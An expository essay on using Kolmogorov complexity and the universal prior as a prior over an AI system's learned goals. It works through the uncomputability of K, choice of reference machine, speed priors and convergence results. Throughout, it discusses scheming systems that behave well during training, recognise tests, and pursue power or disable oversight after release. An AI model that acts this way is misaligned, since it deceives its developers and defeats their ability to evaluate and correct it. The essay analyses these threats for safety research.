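# Kolmogorov complexity as a prior over the goals an AI system has learned

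## Why inferring an AI system's goal needs a prior, and how program length supplies one

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Mathematicians developed it in the 1960s to study prediction, information and randomness. Some AI safety researchers apply it to the problem of inferring an AI system's goal when its behaviour fits several possible goals. They propose writing each possible goal as a program and treating goals with shorter programs as more likely.

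Developers have to infer a modern AI system's goals from a record of its behaviour, because nobody writes those goals into its code. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes how developers "grow" AI assistants by training them on vast amounts of data instead of programming them like ordinary software.

Suppose an AI assistant follows instructions, admits its mistakes and earns high marks from its raters all through training. Perhaps it aims to do what users ask. Perhaps it aims to get high marks, and does what users ask to get them. Or it may have an unrelated goal, such as gaining influence once it is in wide use, and behave well because its developers would retrain it if it behaved badly. Behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later is called scheming. Carlsmith (2023) argued in *Scheming AIs* that if good conduct in training is a good way to gain power, then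 a very wide variety of goals would lead to good conduct.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a messier possibility. A system might have no single aim, only a set of habits that happened to earn reward, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the post's idealised picture, this system acts the same way in training as systems with a single aim, because they all do whatever training rewards most. After release, a system that seeks long-run power would look for chances to disable oversight, but one with only habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out an elaborate new strategy.

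Bayes' rule shows why more of the same good behaviour does not help. Let D be the record of behaviour, and let G₁ and G₂ be two candidate goals, meaning goals that both fit the record. Then

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = [P(D | G₁) / P(D | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

The left side gives the posterior odds, which express how much likelier one goal is than the other given the record. The middle bracket compares how well the two goals predict the record. The last bracket holds the prior odds, which an observer must set before seeing the record. If both goals predict the record equally well, the middle bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In that case, an observer who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the ratings goal will still be at 3 to 1 after ten thousand flawless conversations.

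So the judgement depends on the prior, and Bayesian theory gives little guidance on how to choose one. On the standard view, as described in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating, but the starting distribution expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify in an absolute sense. We can't avoid such assumptions by weighting all goals equally, because there are infinitely many possible goals, and infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity. If we use a finite list instead, the result depends on who drew it up, since one person might count "obtain high ratings" as a single goal and another might count one goal for every rating scale. Some goals have to get more weight than others, and program length is one rule for deciding which.

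### Measuring an object by its shortest program

Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can imitate every other computer. Given a description of another computer followed by that computer's program, it produces the same output. Any general-purpose programming language is in effect a universal machine. We choose one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop.

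*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which is long but simple. Its program needs only a short instruction to keep printing 1 and the number 10,000, which takes 14 binary digits to write. A short program can also generate the first 10,000 digits of π. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far more strings than short programs. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

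Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as a separate input. If y contains x, K(x|y) can be a few bits, however long x is. Kolmogorov's *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968; published in Russian in 1965) began with this conditional quantity and derived plain K from it.

Goals are often functions rather than strings. Grünwald and Vitányi extend the definition to functions by taking K of a function to be the length of the shortest program that computes its value on any input, to any requested precision.

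### Turning lengths into probabilities

Ray Solomonoff came to the idea first, while working on prediction. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace it to a technical report of November 1960, in which Solomonoff gave a sequence of symbols the probability 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest binary description has n digits. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, developed this into several prediction methods, one of which bases prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that a universal machine needs to produce a sequence. Kolmogorov reached the complexity measure independently, by his own account in 1963–64, and Gregory Chaitin did so soon after. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff had already arrived at it as a by-product of his work on the prior, which was his main interest.

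The universal prior gives an object x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)). To see why, suppose somebody writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so objects with short programs turn up more often than objects without them.

Solomonoff's 1960 report needed a correction to keep the total weight of all programs finite. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so if every string counts as a program with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the strings of each length contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff introduced an extra factor that shrinks as strings get longer. A cleaner solution is to allow only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Chaitin rebuilt the subject on that requirement in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*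 (1975).

Assigning each program an interval of the line from 0 to 1 shows why this works. The program 0 takes the left half, 10 takes the next quarter, and 110 and 111 take the two remaining eighths. A program of n bits takes an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, which contains the intervals of all longer strings that begin with that program. If no program is the beginning of another, no two intervals overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. K counts only one program for each object, so the weights 2^(−K(x)) also add up to at most 1. Their total is in fact less than 1, because some runs of coin tosses never yield a program that finishes. Dividing every weight by the total would make the weights add up to 1 without changing the ratios between them.

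An object x can have many programs, but 2^(−K(x)) counts only the shortest. Chaitin proved that the probability of coin tosses producing x, summed over all its programs, equals 2^(−K(x)) to within a constant factor, so leaving out the longer programs makes little difference.

Sterkenburg cautions that an object is simple only relative to a description method, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution. Any description method, however odd, corresponds to a probability distribution in which shorter descriptions are more likely, so choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior.

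### A difference of 12 bits

Return to the assistant, and suppose that the shortest program for the goal "obtain high ratings" is 12 bits shorter than the shortest program for "do what the user asks". The figure is invented. Under the universal prior the odds between the two goals are

2^(−K(ratings)) / 2^(−K(user)) = 2^(K(user) − K(ratings)) = 2¹² = 4,096

Both goals fit the record equally well, so the odds after training are still 4,096 to 1 in favour of the ratings goal. If there were no other candidates, its probability would be about 99.98%. This high confidence comes from a difference of only 12 bits, less than a computer uses to store two letters of English text.

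Now suppose the developers find a task on which the two goals disagree. Because of a fault in the scoring software, a false report of success would earn full marks, and the user would never find out. The system honestly reports that it failed. Suppose the probability of this is 0.8 if the system aims to do what the user asks and 0.05 if it aims at ratings. The honest report is then 16 times as probable under the longer goal, so it offsets 4 bits of the 12-bit prior gap and reduces the odds in favour of ratings from 4,096 to 1 to 256 to 1. If the outcomes are independent given the goal, two more honest reports make the odds even, and a fourth makes them 16 to 1 in favour of the longer goal.

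A lead of 12 bits is therefore easy to overturn when tests separate the goals. Such tests are much less useful for detecting scheming, because a scheming system that suspects a test would report its failure just as an honest one would. The odds between scheming and honest service would then stay close to the prior odds.

The 4,096-to-1 ratio also compares only two goals. If 4,096 different goals fit the record, each 12 bits longer than the ratings goal, then together they have the same weight as the ratings goal. A large set of complicated goals can therefore have as much total weight as one simple goal, which matters for Carlsmith's point that very many goals could motivate scheming. The 12-bit gap depends on the choice of reference machine, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits.

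### What the program has to describe

Before doing this arithmetic, we have to write the goal as an object that a program can output, such as a reward function or a utility function. A reward function assigns a number to each step the system takes, given the situation before, the action and the situation after. A utility function scores whole outcomes or whole histories. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a measure of goal-directedness by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and equates the length of a utility function with its Kolmogorov complexity on a given machine. Roughly, the measure compares that length with the length of the simplest policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does at least as well by the utility function as the system does. If the utility function is much shorter than the policy, the goal is a compact explanation of complicated behaviour.

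*Universal Intelligence* (2007) applies the same 2^(−K) weight to environments, each of which contains a goal in the form of the rewards it gives. Averaging an agent's performance across all environments with these weights gives a score for its general ability, but doesn't identify which goal the agent has.

A goal can also refer to something the system already represents. A capable assistant needs an internal model of the world that includes concepts such as users, ratings, honesty and influence. Its goal might then be a small addition that points to one of those concepts. The relevant quantity is then K(goal | world model), which can be much smaller than K(goal).

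The numbers in this example are made up to show the scale. Written from scratch, "do what the user asks" needs a definition of a user, an account of what sentences mean and a standard for having done what a sentence requests, which could plausibly take several million bits. "Keep the number in this memory cell high" might take a few hundred. Given these lengths, the universal prior would all but rule out the helpful goal. But if the program already has a world model that lists a million concepts, twenty bits are enough to pick out any one of them, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million. "What the user asks" then takes no more bits to pick out than "the rating", so the difference of millions of bits almost disappears. Carlsmith argues similarly that schemers and other systems all need detailed concepts of things like human values and reward, so a schemer can save bits only in pointing to one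 concept rather than another.

Chaitin's theory makes the relation between the two lengths exact. For a world model W and a goal G,

K(W, G) = K(W) + K(G | W) + a bounded error,

where the machine receives W in the form of its shortest program. If every candidate goal sits in a system with the same world model, K(W) is the same for all of them and drops out of the odds, and only the conditional lengths matter. This makes K(goal | world model) the better quantity for a system that needs its world model whatever it aims at. The cancellation fails if one goal could do its work with a cruder model of the world than another.

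### Goals and the functions that networks compute

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs. A language model's input is text, and its output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A goal is a further description that an observer uses to explain why the function gives the outputs it does, and more than one goal can explain the same function.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats a policy as a reward combined with a planner that turns the reward into actions. A planner that maximises a reward R chooses the same actions as one that minimises the opposite reward, −R, on every input, both in training and outside it.

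Assuming that the planner maximises reward does not remove the ambiguity about its goal. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example from a small grid world, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from examples. Its predictions were accurate, but it had learned a different rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules agree on the training examples because the agent hides the block when it stands on it. When the researchers deleted the block from the picture, the network returned a value close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. They then trained some agents on the true reward and others on the learned one. The two groups earned almost identical returns, even in a world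 with two goal blocks, where the learned reward gave quite different values from the true one. The paper also describes a world where the agents would behave differently. If the world contained an object that removes all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

Goals and functions also tend to differ in length. Michaud and colleagues expect objectives to be simpler, in general, than the means of achieving them, and borrow an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will end up there. The goal "get to the airport" is much shorter than a rule that gives the right turn at every junction. If a system works by applying a planner and a world model to a goal, its function is at most as long as those three parts together,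 plus a constant, so a shorter goal lowers the limit on the function's length. A short function does not imply a short goal, however, because it might come from a few fixed habits and contain no goal at all.

The distinction matters because training acts on functions. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Gradient descent measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the result, makes all those changes and repeats the process many times. The released system has the parameters it had when training stopped.

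Gradient descent doesn't measure program length, so any preference for short programs has to emerge indirectly. Carlsmith describes a hypothesis from Chris Mingard and collaborators, who suggest that gradient descent acts roughly like drawing random starting parameters repeatedly until one draw performs as well as the trained network. The distribution of random parameters would then serve as the prior in Bayes' rule, and researchers could check whether it resembles the universal prior. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes also matters, in which case training only partly resembles Bayes' rule.

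Inferring goals from program length therefore depends on three questions. Does K rank goals in a definite order, given that no program can compute it in general and its values depend on the reference machine? Do trained networks tend towards functions of low K, or towards functions that are simple in some other sense? If networks are biased towards simple functions, are they also biased towards simple goals?

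## Theorems on computing Kolmogorov complexity

On a fixed reference machine, K puts all goals in a definite order, by the length of each goal's shortest program. But no program can compute K for every object, and mathematical proof can establish only some of the comparisons we want to make.

### Why no program can compute K

Trying programs in order of length until one prints x fails as a way to compute K(x), because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them. A 300-bit program that has run for a year without printing anything might print x tomorrow or never. A better method might conceivably avoid this problem, so a proof that K(x) can't be computed has to rule out every method.

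Suppose a 100,000-bit program takes any string and returns its K. We can put it inside a larger program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above 1,000,000. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to 1,000,000 bits. The larger program contains the 100,000-bit program, a short loop and the number 1,000,000, so if we allow 1,000 bits for the loop and the number, it is 101,000 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist. A longer program for K leads to the same contradiction, because we can raise the threshold tenfold by adding only a few bits.

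*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents the proof as a counterpart of Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the least number that takes more than a hundred words to define". That phrase seems to define the number in twelve words.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) sets out a stronger form of the result. No program can compute K correctly for every string in any infinite set, even if it is allowed to return no answer for all other strings. People can still work out K for particular strings.

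### Upper bounds and Chaitin's limit on lower bounds

A simple procedure approaches K(x) from above. It runs every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, then increases t and repeats. Because the recorded length is a whole number and can only fall, it reaches K(x) after some finite time and stays there, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) points out.

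In general, nobody can tell when the estimate has reached K. A test for this would let us compute K, which is uncomputable, by running the procedure until the test succeeded. A fixed time limit does not guarantee a close estimate either, since Vitányi shows that for any limit t and any margin, the estimates for infinitely many strings are still too high by more than that margin.

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, showed that mathematicians can prove lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity by reasoning instead of running programs, but only up to a point. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical way to check proofs. If such a system proves only true statements about complexity, there is a limit on n above which it can't prove "K(x) > n" for any particular x.

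The argument resembles the last one. A program can search the system's proofs for one showing that some string has K above n, and print that string if it finds one. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number n. Only the space needed to write n grows with n, and it grows very slowly, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the search never succeeds, even though all but finitely many strings have K above n. We can prove that over 99.9% of million-bit strings have a K of at least 999,990, yet be unable to prove it of any particular one.

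The limit can be quite low. Baez (2016) reports in *Surprises in Logic* that Chaitin put it at no more than N + 2,359 bits for one version of the programming language LISP, where N is the length of a LISP program that encodes the axioms. Baez also asked the programmer Bruce Smith for a rough guess using standard arithmetic and a reasonable language, and Smith estimated a few thousand bytes.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, rejects Chaitin's view that the limit measures how powerful the axioms are. Every way of numbering the possible programs gives a limit, but its value depends on the numbering, and for any given system some legitimate numbering makes it zero.

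Extra axioms can raise the limit on the values of K that a formal system can prove. Chaitin showed that one axiom of about n bits is enough to settle K for every string with K up to n. The axiom gives the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually halt. With that number, we could run all of those programs until that many had halted, knowing that the rest never would. But somebody has to supply the right number, and the resulting proofs would be enormously long.

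### Two goals with encodings of 900 and 1,100 bits

Suppose a researcher manages to write "obtain high ratings" as a 900-bit program and "do what the user asks" as a 1,100-bit program, with the same world model as a free input to both. Then

K(ratings | world model) ≤ 900 and K(user | world model) ≤ 1,100.

These are both upper bounds, so we can't tell from them which goal is simpler. If we treated them as exact, the universal prior would favour the ratings goal by 2²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁶⁰ to 1. If somebody then found a 600-bit program for the user goal, the same method would favour that goal by 2³⁰⁰ to 1. Further searching could reverse the order again, so the estimated odds depend partly on how hard people have looked for short programs.

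People can write much shorter programs with practice. Baez describes a 2009 animated video of an alien landscape, generated by a program of less than 4 kilobytes on an ordinary Windows computer. The programmers relied partly on the operating system and graphics software, but they also used tricks that hobbyists had developed over decades, and nobody has spent that long shortening descriptions of goals.

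Proving that no program of 900 bits or fewer produces the user goal would establish that the ratings goal is simpler. A bound that small may lie below Chaitin's limit, so a proof could exist. But checking directly would require ruling out about 2⁹⁰¹ programs, including those that never halt. Specifying "do what the user asks" from scratch, without a world model, may well take several million bits, but on an ordinary reference machine no proof from the usual axioms could show that it takes anywhere near that many.

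A program that specifies a goal proves that the goal's complexity is no greater than the program's length. It also guarantees the goal a minimum prior weight, which is 2^(−1,100) for the user goal. The weights of all the rival goals sum to at most 1, so the user goal becomes more probable than all of them combined once the record is 2^(1,100) times as probable under it as under any rival. In the earlier example of faulty scoring software, an honest report counted 4 bits against the ratings goal. If each report counted that much against every rival, 275 reports would be enough, whatever the true value of K. This guarantee doesn't help against a schemer that gives the same honest reports.

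### Substitutes that a program can compute

Researchers who need numbers have to measure something other than K. File compressors are the most familiar option. Lempel–Ziv compressors replace repeated stretches of data with short references to an earlier occurrence. The combined length of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on K.

Vitányi thinks this bound is close to K for natural data, assuming that such data mostly contain regularities that a good compressor finds and no complicated mathematical constructs such as π. The bound can be far from K when this assumption fails. For example, a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds almost no useful repetition in the digits of π, although a short program prints them all.

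That assumption seems doubtful for goals. A utility function can be a short mathematical rule whose values look patternless when listed in a table. The compressed length also depends on whether we compress the table or the code that generates it. Researchers who study neural networks use Lempel–Ziv lengths as a proxy for K, but they measure the functions that networks compute, and a goal would still have to be inferred from such a function.

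Minimum description length fixes a code in advance, so an undiscovered shorter program cannot change a hypothesis's length. It selects the hypothesis that minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. If two goals fit the data equally well, the second length is the same for both, and the method selects the goal with the shorter code. With a suitable code, the lengths of 900 and 1,100 bits would be exact, and the ratings goal would be simpler under that code.

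The difficulty is now choosing the code, which sets the prior just as the choice of reference machine does. A designer who gives "rating" a 10-bit codeword and "what the user asks" a 30-bit codeword has manually set the prior odds at about a million to one in favor of "rating". That might be a sensible choice, but the arithmetic can't justify it.

A third approach is to list every program in a small language. If the language has no unbounded loops, every program stops, so we can find the shortest description of an object by trying programs in order of length. This is manageable up to 20 bits, where there are about two million programs, but hopeless at 900 bits. The restriction also excludes any goal that the language can't express.

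One popular version runs many small Turing machines (simple abstract computers), counts how often each string comes out, and converts the frequencies into estimates of K using the theorem that links K to coin tosses. Vitányi objects that the constant factor in the theorem's known proof corresponds to an error of far more than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities of perhaps 20 bits or less. The estimates are suggestive, but nobody can prove them correct. The same worry applies to goals that are short pointers into a world model, since a 20-bit pointer is much smaller than the possible error.

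Vitányi also reports a surprising positive result from other researchers. Given a string, an algorithm can produce in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the string's length) a short list of candidate programs, at least one of which is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program that outputs the string. In general, the algorithm can't identify which one.

### Adding running time to program length

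Levin's measure Kt counts running time as well as length. For a program p that prints x in t(p, x) steps,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Each doubling of the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program.

This makes the measure computable, because we no longer need to know whether a slow program would eventually halt. Suppose we find a program for x whose length in bits plus the log₂ of its running time is 50. A 30-bit program can have a lower total only if it finishes in fewer than 2²⁰ steps, so we can stop running it after that.

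Speed priors give less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one in which each program p that computes x adds 2^(−|p|) divided by its running time to the probability of x. The strings that need more than t steps to compute then have a total probability of at most 1/t. The paper includes a proof that if some program generates a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on this prior makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

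A computable prior can still be impractical to compute. Filan and colleagues' method for computing their prior takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially with the length of the string. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior takes exponential time. Filan and colleagues show that neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time to any fixed level of accuracy.

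The time penalty matters for inferring goals because a goal can be short to state but slow to act on. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay about which systems training would favour, describes a schemer with the simplest possible objective. In each training episode, the schemer has to work out that it should pass training, and then what the training process rewards. An honest system has a longer program because it stores a description of the training objective, but it has less to compute because it can start on the task at once.

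An invented example shows how the order can change. Suppose the schemer's whole program is 1,000 bits long and the honest one is 1,010. On length alone, the schemer is favoured by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that the honest system takes 2²⁰ steps to choose an action, about a million, and the schemer takes 2³⁵, about 34 billion. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the steps to the length gives totals of 1,030 for the honest system and 1,035 for the schemer, so the honest system is favoured by 32 to 1. If the schemer needed only 2²⁵ steps, its total would be 1,025 and it would still be favoured. With a 10-bit advantage in length, the schemer loses only if it is more than 1,024 times slower.

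The penalty here applies to systems, not goals. A program might print the schemer's objective almost instantly, so the Kt of the objective would not include the extra reasoning.

The essay also considers a faster schemer, which stores the training objective and switches to its own goal when it detects that training is over. This schemer is both longer and slower than the honest system, because it needs an extra objective and an extra check. The slower schemer is the harder case, because the comparison depends on how time is weighed against length. The essay argues that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, since a search has to consider wrong answers too, but describes this as a vague intuition.

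The rate may not be favourable in practice. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a sharp time penalty would eliminate the extra reasoning that deception needs, but argues that with large models and varied tasks, both speed and simplicity priors may select systems that learn how to do each task as they meet it. Networks also usually run for a set number of layers, so a system that fits within the limit is not penalised for using all of it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes that a system with memory between episodes could do the extra reasoning once and keep the answer.

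### Putnam's diagonal argument

The main theoretical attraction of the universal prior is that a predictor based on it eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, argued that no computable method can do this. That would rule out any computable approximation to the prior, however good.

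Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor that reads a sequence of bits and assigns probabilities to the next one, we can construct a sequence that it predicts no better than chance. At each step, we run the predictor and choose a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 0.5. For example, if it assigns 0.7 to a 1, the next bit is 0.

This sequence is computable because the predictor is, so another program could generate it and predict every bit with certainty. But the original predictor never assigns a probability above 0.5 to the bit that comes next, however many earlier bits it is given. The same construction gives, for every computable predictor, a computable sequence that it fails to predict.

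Every computable approximation to the universal prior is a computable predictor, so it can't be universally reliable. Running it longer doesn't solve this, because we have to stop at some point to get a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies. If no computable rule decides, we can't reach the ideal in practice. A longer run also won't necessarily give a better prediction. A prediction is a ratio of two weights, and although the estimate of each weight only rises, their ratio can rise or fall.

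Filan and colleagues use the same construction to prove that speed priors are not computable in polynomial time. Their priors predict all the sequences that programs can generate in polynomial time, so a prior computable in polynomial time would have to predict the sequence constructed to make its predictions fail.

An AI system's behaviour is unlikely to look like a sequence designed to defeat one particular predictor, so the argument doesn't show that approximations will do badly in practice. It does mean that the universal prior's guarantee can't justify ranking goals by compressed length, because the compressor doesn't have that guarantee. The guarantee is also about predicting observations, and even the ideal predictor can leave the odds unchanged between two goals that imply the same behaviour.

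### The universal prior as an ideal

The definition of K is still useful because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, we can use it to turn vague intuitions into theorems even when we can't compute K for most strings. One of his examples is "The overwhelming majority of strings are patternless." Another theorem of this kind relates the length of a world model to the length of a goal. These theorems hold for objects in general, but to judge one AI system we need to compare particular goals.

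In 1997, Solomonoff made the stronger claim that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that make inductive inferences. On this view, the uncomputability of algorithmic probability is no more of a defect than that of other ideals of rationality that real reasoners can only approach. The standard way to approximate algorithmic probability is to cap the number of computation steps and keep raising the cap, which recovers the original definition in the limit.

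Sterkenburg replies that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation in this sense. For any such method, we can design a universal machine that, within some finite bound on computation, emulates only that method. Beyond the bound, the machine can emulate everything else, so it is still universal. A method that expects every pattern to break tomorrow would therefore qualify, and so would its opposite. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions.

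Defenders can answer that we should approximate the prior for a natural machine and ignore contrived ones. Sterkenburg accepts that there may be good arguments for a particular machine, but they would have to come from outside the theory, because the proof of universal reliability covers all universal machines equally. He thinks these arguments would look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

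## Theorems on the choice of reference machine

Even exact values of K for every goal would hold for only one reference machine. Another machine would give different values and might rank the goals differently. The invariance theorem limits how far the values can differ, and most defences of Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure start from it.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, some string of bits makes it behave exactly like V from then on. Call that string a simulator. It does the same job as the interpreter that lets an ordinary computer run Python programs. Write s(U, V) for the length in bits of the shortest simulator of V on U. Then for every object x,

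K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + s(U, V).

The proof puts the simulator in front of the shortest program for x on V, which is K_V(x) bits long. U reads the simulator, runs the rest as V would, and prints x. The combined program has K_V(x) + s(U, V) bits, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The same simulator works for every x, so s(U, V) does not depend on x.

Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + s(V, U). The two values of K therefore differ by at most the length of the longer simulator, which is the invariance constant for this pair of machines. Kolmogorov proved the theorem for conditional complexity, K(x|y), with a constant that depends on neither x nor y. The theorem therefore also applies when we measure a goal's complexity given a world model, without counting the length of the world model.

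With a constant of 300 bits, changing the reference machine can multiply or divide a goal's weight under the universal prior by up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

### When two machines must rank goals the same way

Suppose that goal A is simpler than goal B on U, and we want to know whether the order also holds on V. Moving to V can lengthen A by at most s(V, U) bits and shorten B by at most s(U, V) bits. If both happen at once,

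K_V(B) − K_V(A) ≥ [K_U(B) − K_U(A)] − [s(U, V) + s(V, U)].

The theorem therefore guarantees the same order on V only if the gap on U exceeds the sum of the two simulator lengths. If the gap is smaller, the order may or may not be the same.

If the simulators are 300 bits long in each direction and A is 40 bits simpler than B on U, the universal prior on U favours A by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. On V, the gap can lie anywhere between 640 bits in favour of A and 560 bits in favour of B. One observer could therefore be practically certain of A and another practically certain of B, without either making an arithmetic error. The gap on U would have to exceed 600 bits to guarantee that V also favours A.

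A world model makes the guarantee harder to reach. It shortens the goals, perhaps to pointers of about twenty bits, but it doesn't shorten the simulators, and two pointers of that size can't differ in length by anything like 600 bits.

### A one-bit program for any goal

The worst case is easy to build. It is a machine V that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, V prints the goal "do what the user asks" and stops. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input exactly as U would. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit, a 1, added to the front.

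If the lengths from the earlier example are exact on U, "obtain high ratings" takes 900 bits and "do what the user asks" takes 1,100. On V the user goal takes 1 bit and the ratings goal takes 901. The odds are therefore 2²⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the ratings goal on U, and 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the user goal on V. Half of all coin-toss programs on V begin with 0, so the user goal has at least half of the total weight before anyone observes the assistant's behaviour. The same design works for a schemer's goal, or for several goals at once. The designer can put three goals in any order by giving them the codewords 0, 10 and 110 and using 111 as the signal to behave like U.

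*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes a universal machine rigged to give a particular string of a million coin tosses a probability above one half. On an ordinary machine, the same string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The rigged machine looks unnatural, but it meets the definition of a universal machine.

### Longer data and fixed goals

The invariance constant matters less as data get longer. If it is 300 bits, the values of K under two machines differ by at most 0.0003 bits per symbol for a million-bit sequence, and the limit is a thousand times smaller for a billion-bit sequence. Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per symbol converge only if we fix the two machines first and then let the sequence grow. If we instead fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

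The description of a goal such as "obtain high ratings" does not get longer as the assistant handles more conversations, so the constant in the invariance theorem never becomes small relative to it. Kolmogorov designed the theorem for amounts of information so large that the constant is negligible, and he thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100.

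As the record of behaviour grows, however, defenders of the universal prior can appeal to a convergence theorem. By the invariance theorem, any universal prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that another universal prior gives it, so the two agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the two priors' predictions almost surely merge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of universal priors there are still some exceptional sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

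This helps less with goals than it seems to. Suppose an assistant has behaved well in a million training episodes. On an ordinary machine, a program for always behaving well is shorter than one for behaving well until release and badly afterwards. On an odd enough machine, the reverse is true. Both machines lead to the same forecast for the next training episode but opposite forecasts for the day of release. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 with the invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if no one has and it is blue, so all the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue.

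Priors based on different reference machines will converge on the goals themselves only if there is evidence that distinguishes between those goals. Each honest report like those in the faulty-scoring example provides 4 bits of such evidence, so 150 of them would offset even a 600-bit disagreement between machines, unless the system is a schemer that recognises the tests.

Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that anyone who has to compute predictions cannot rely even on their convergence. Defenders of universal priors answer worries about the choice of machine by saying that all such priors converge, and worries about uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different sequences. They then fail the condition of the convergence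 theorem. A more recent theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of them must then give positive probability to their approaching maximal disagreement on the same evidence.

Two simple predictors show how this can happen. One gives each new bit a probability of one half of being 0, whatever came before. The other gives it a probability of one. On an endless run of zeros, their predictions differ by one half at every step, so more data do not bring them closer. Neither is a reasonable approximation to the universal prior, but both are computable.

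We could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this would mean assuming, before seeing any data, that certain computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. We could instead treat the approximations as only tools for calculating, and the uncomputable prior as what the reasoner really believes. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any physical reasoner, human or artificial, can hold an uncomputable prior. Choosing one natural machine would not be enough either, because different approximations to its prior might still disagree forever.

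### Agents that never test their prior

Agents that act on a universal prior depend on the choice of reference machine even more than predictors do. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, weights every computable environment by the universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour.

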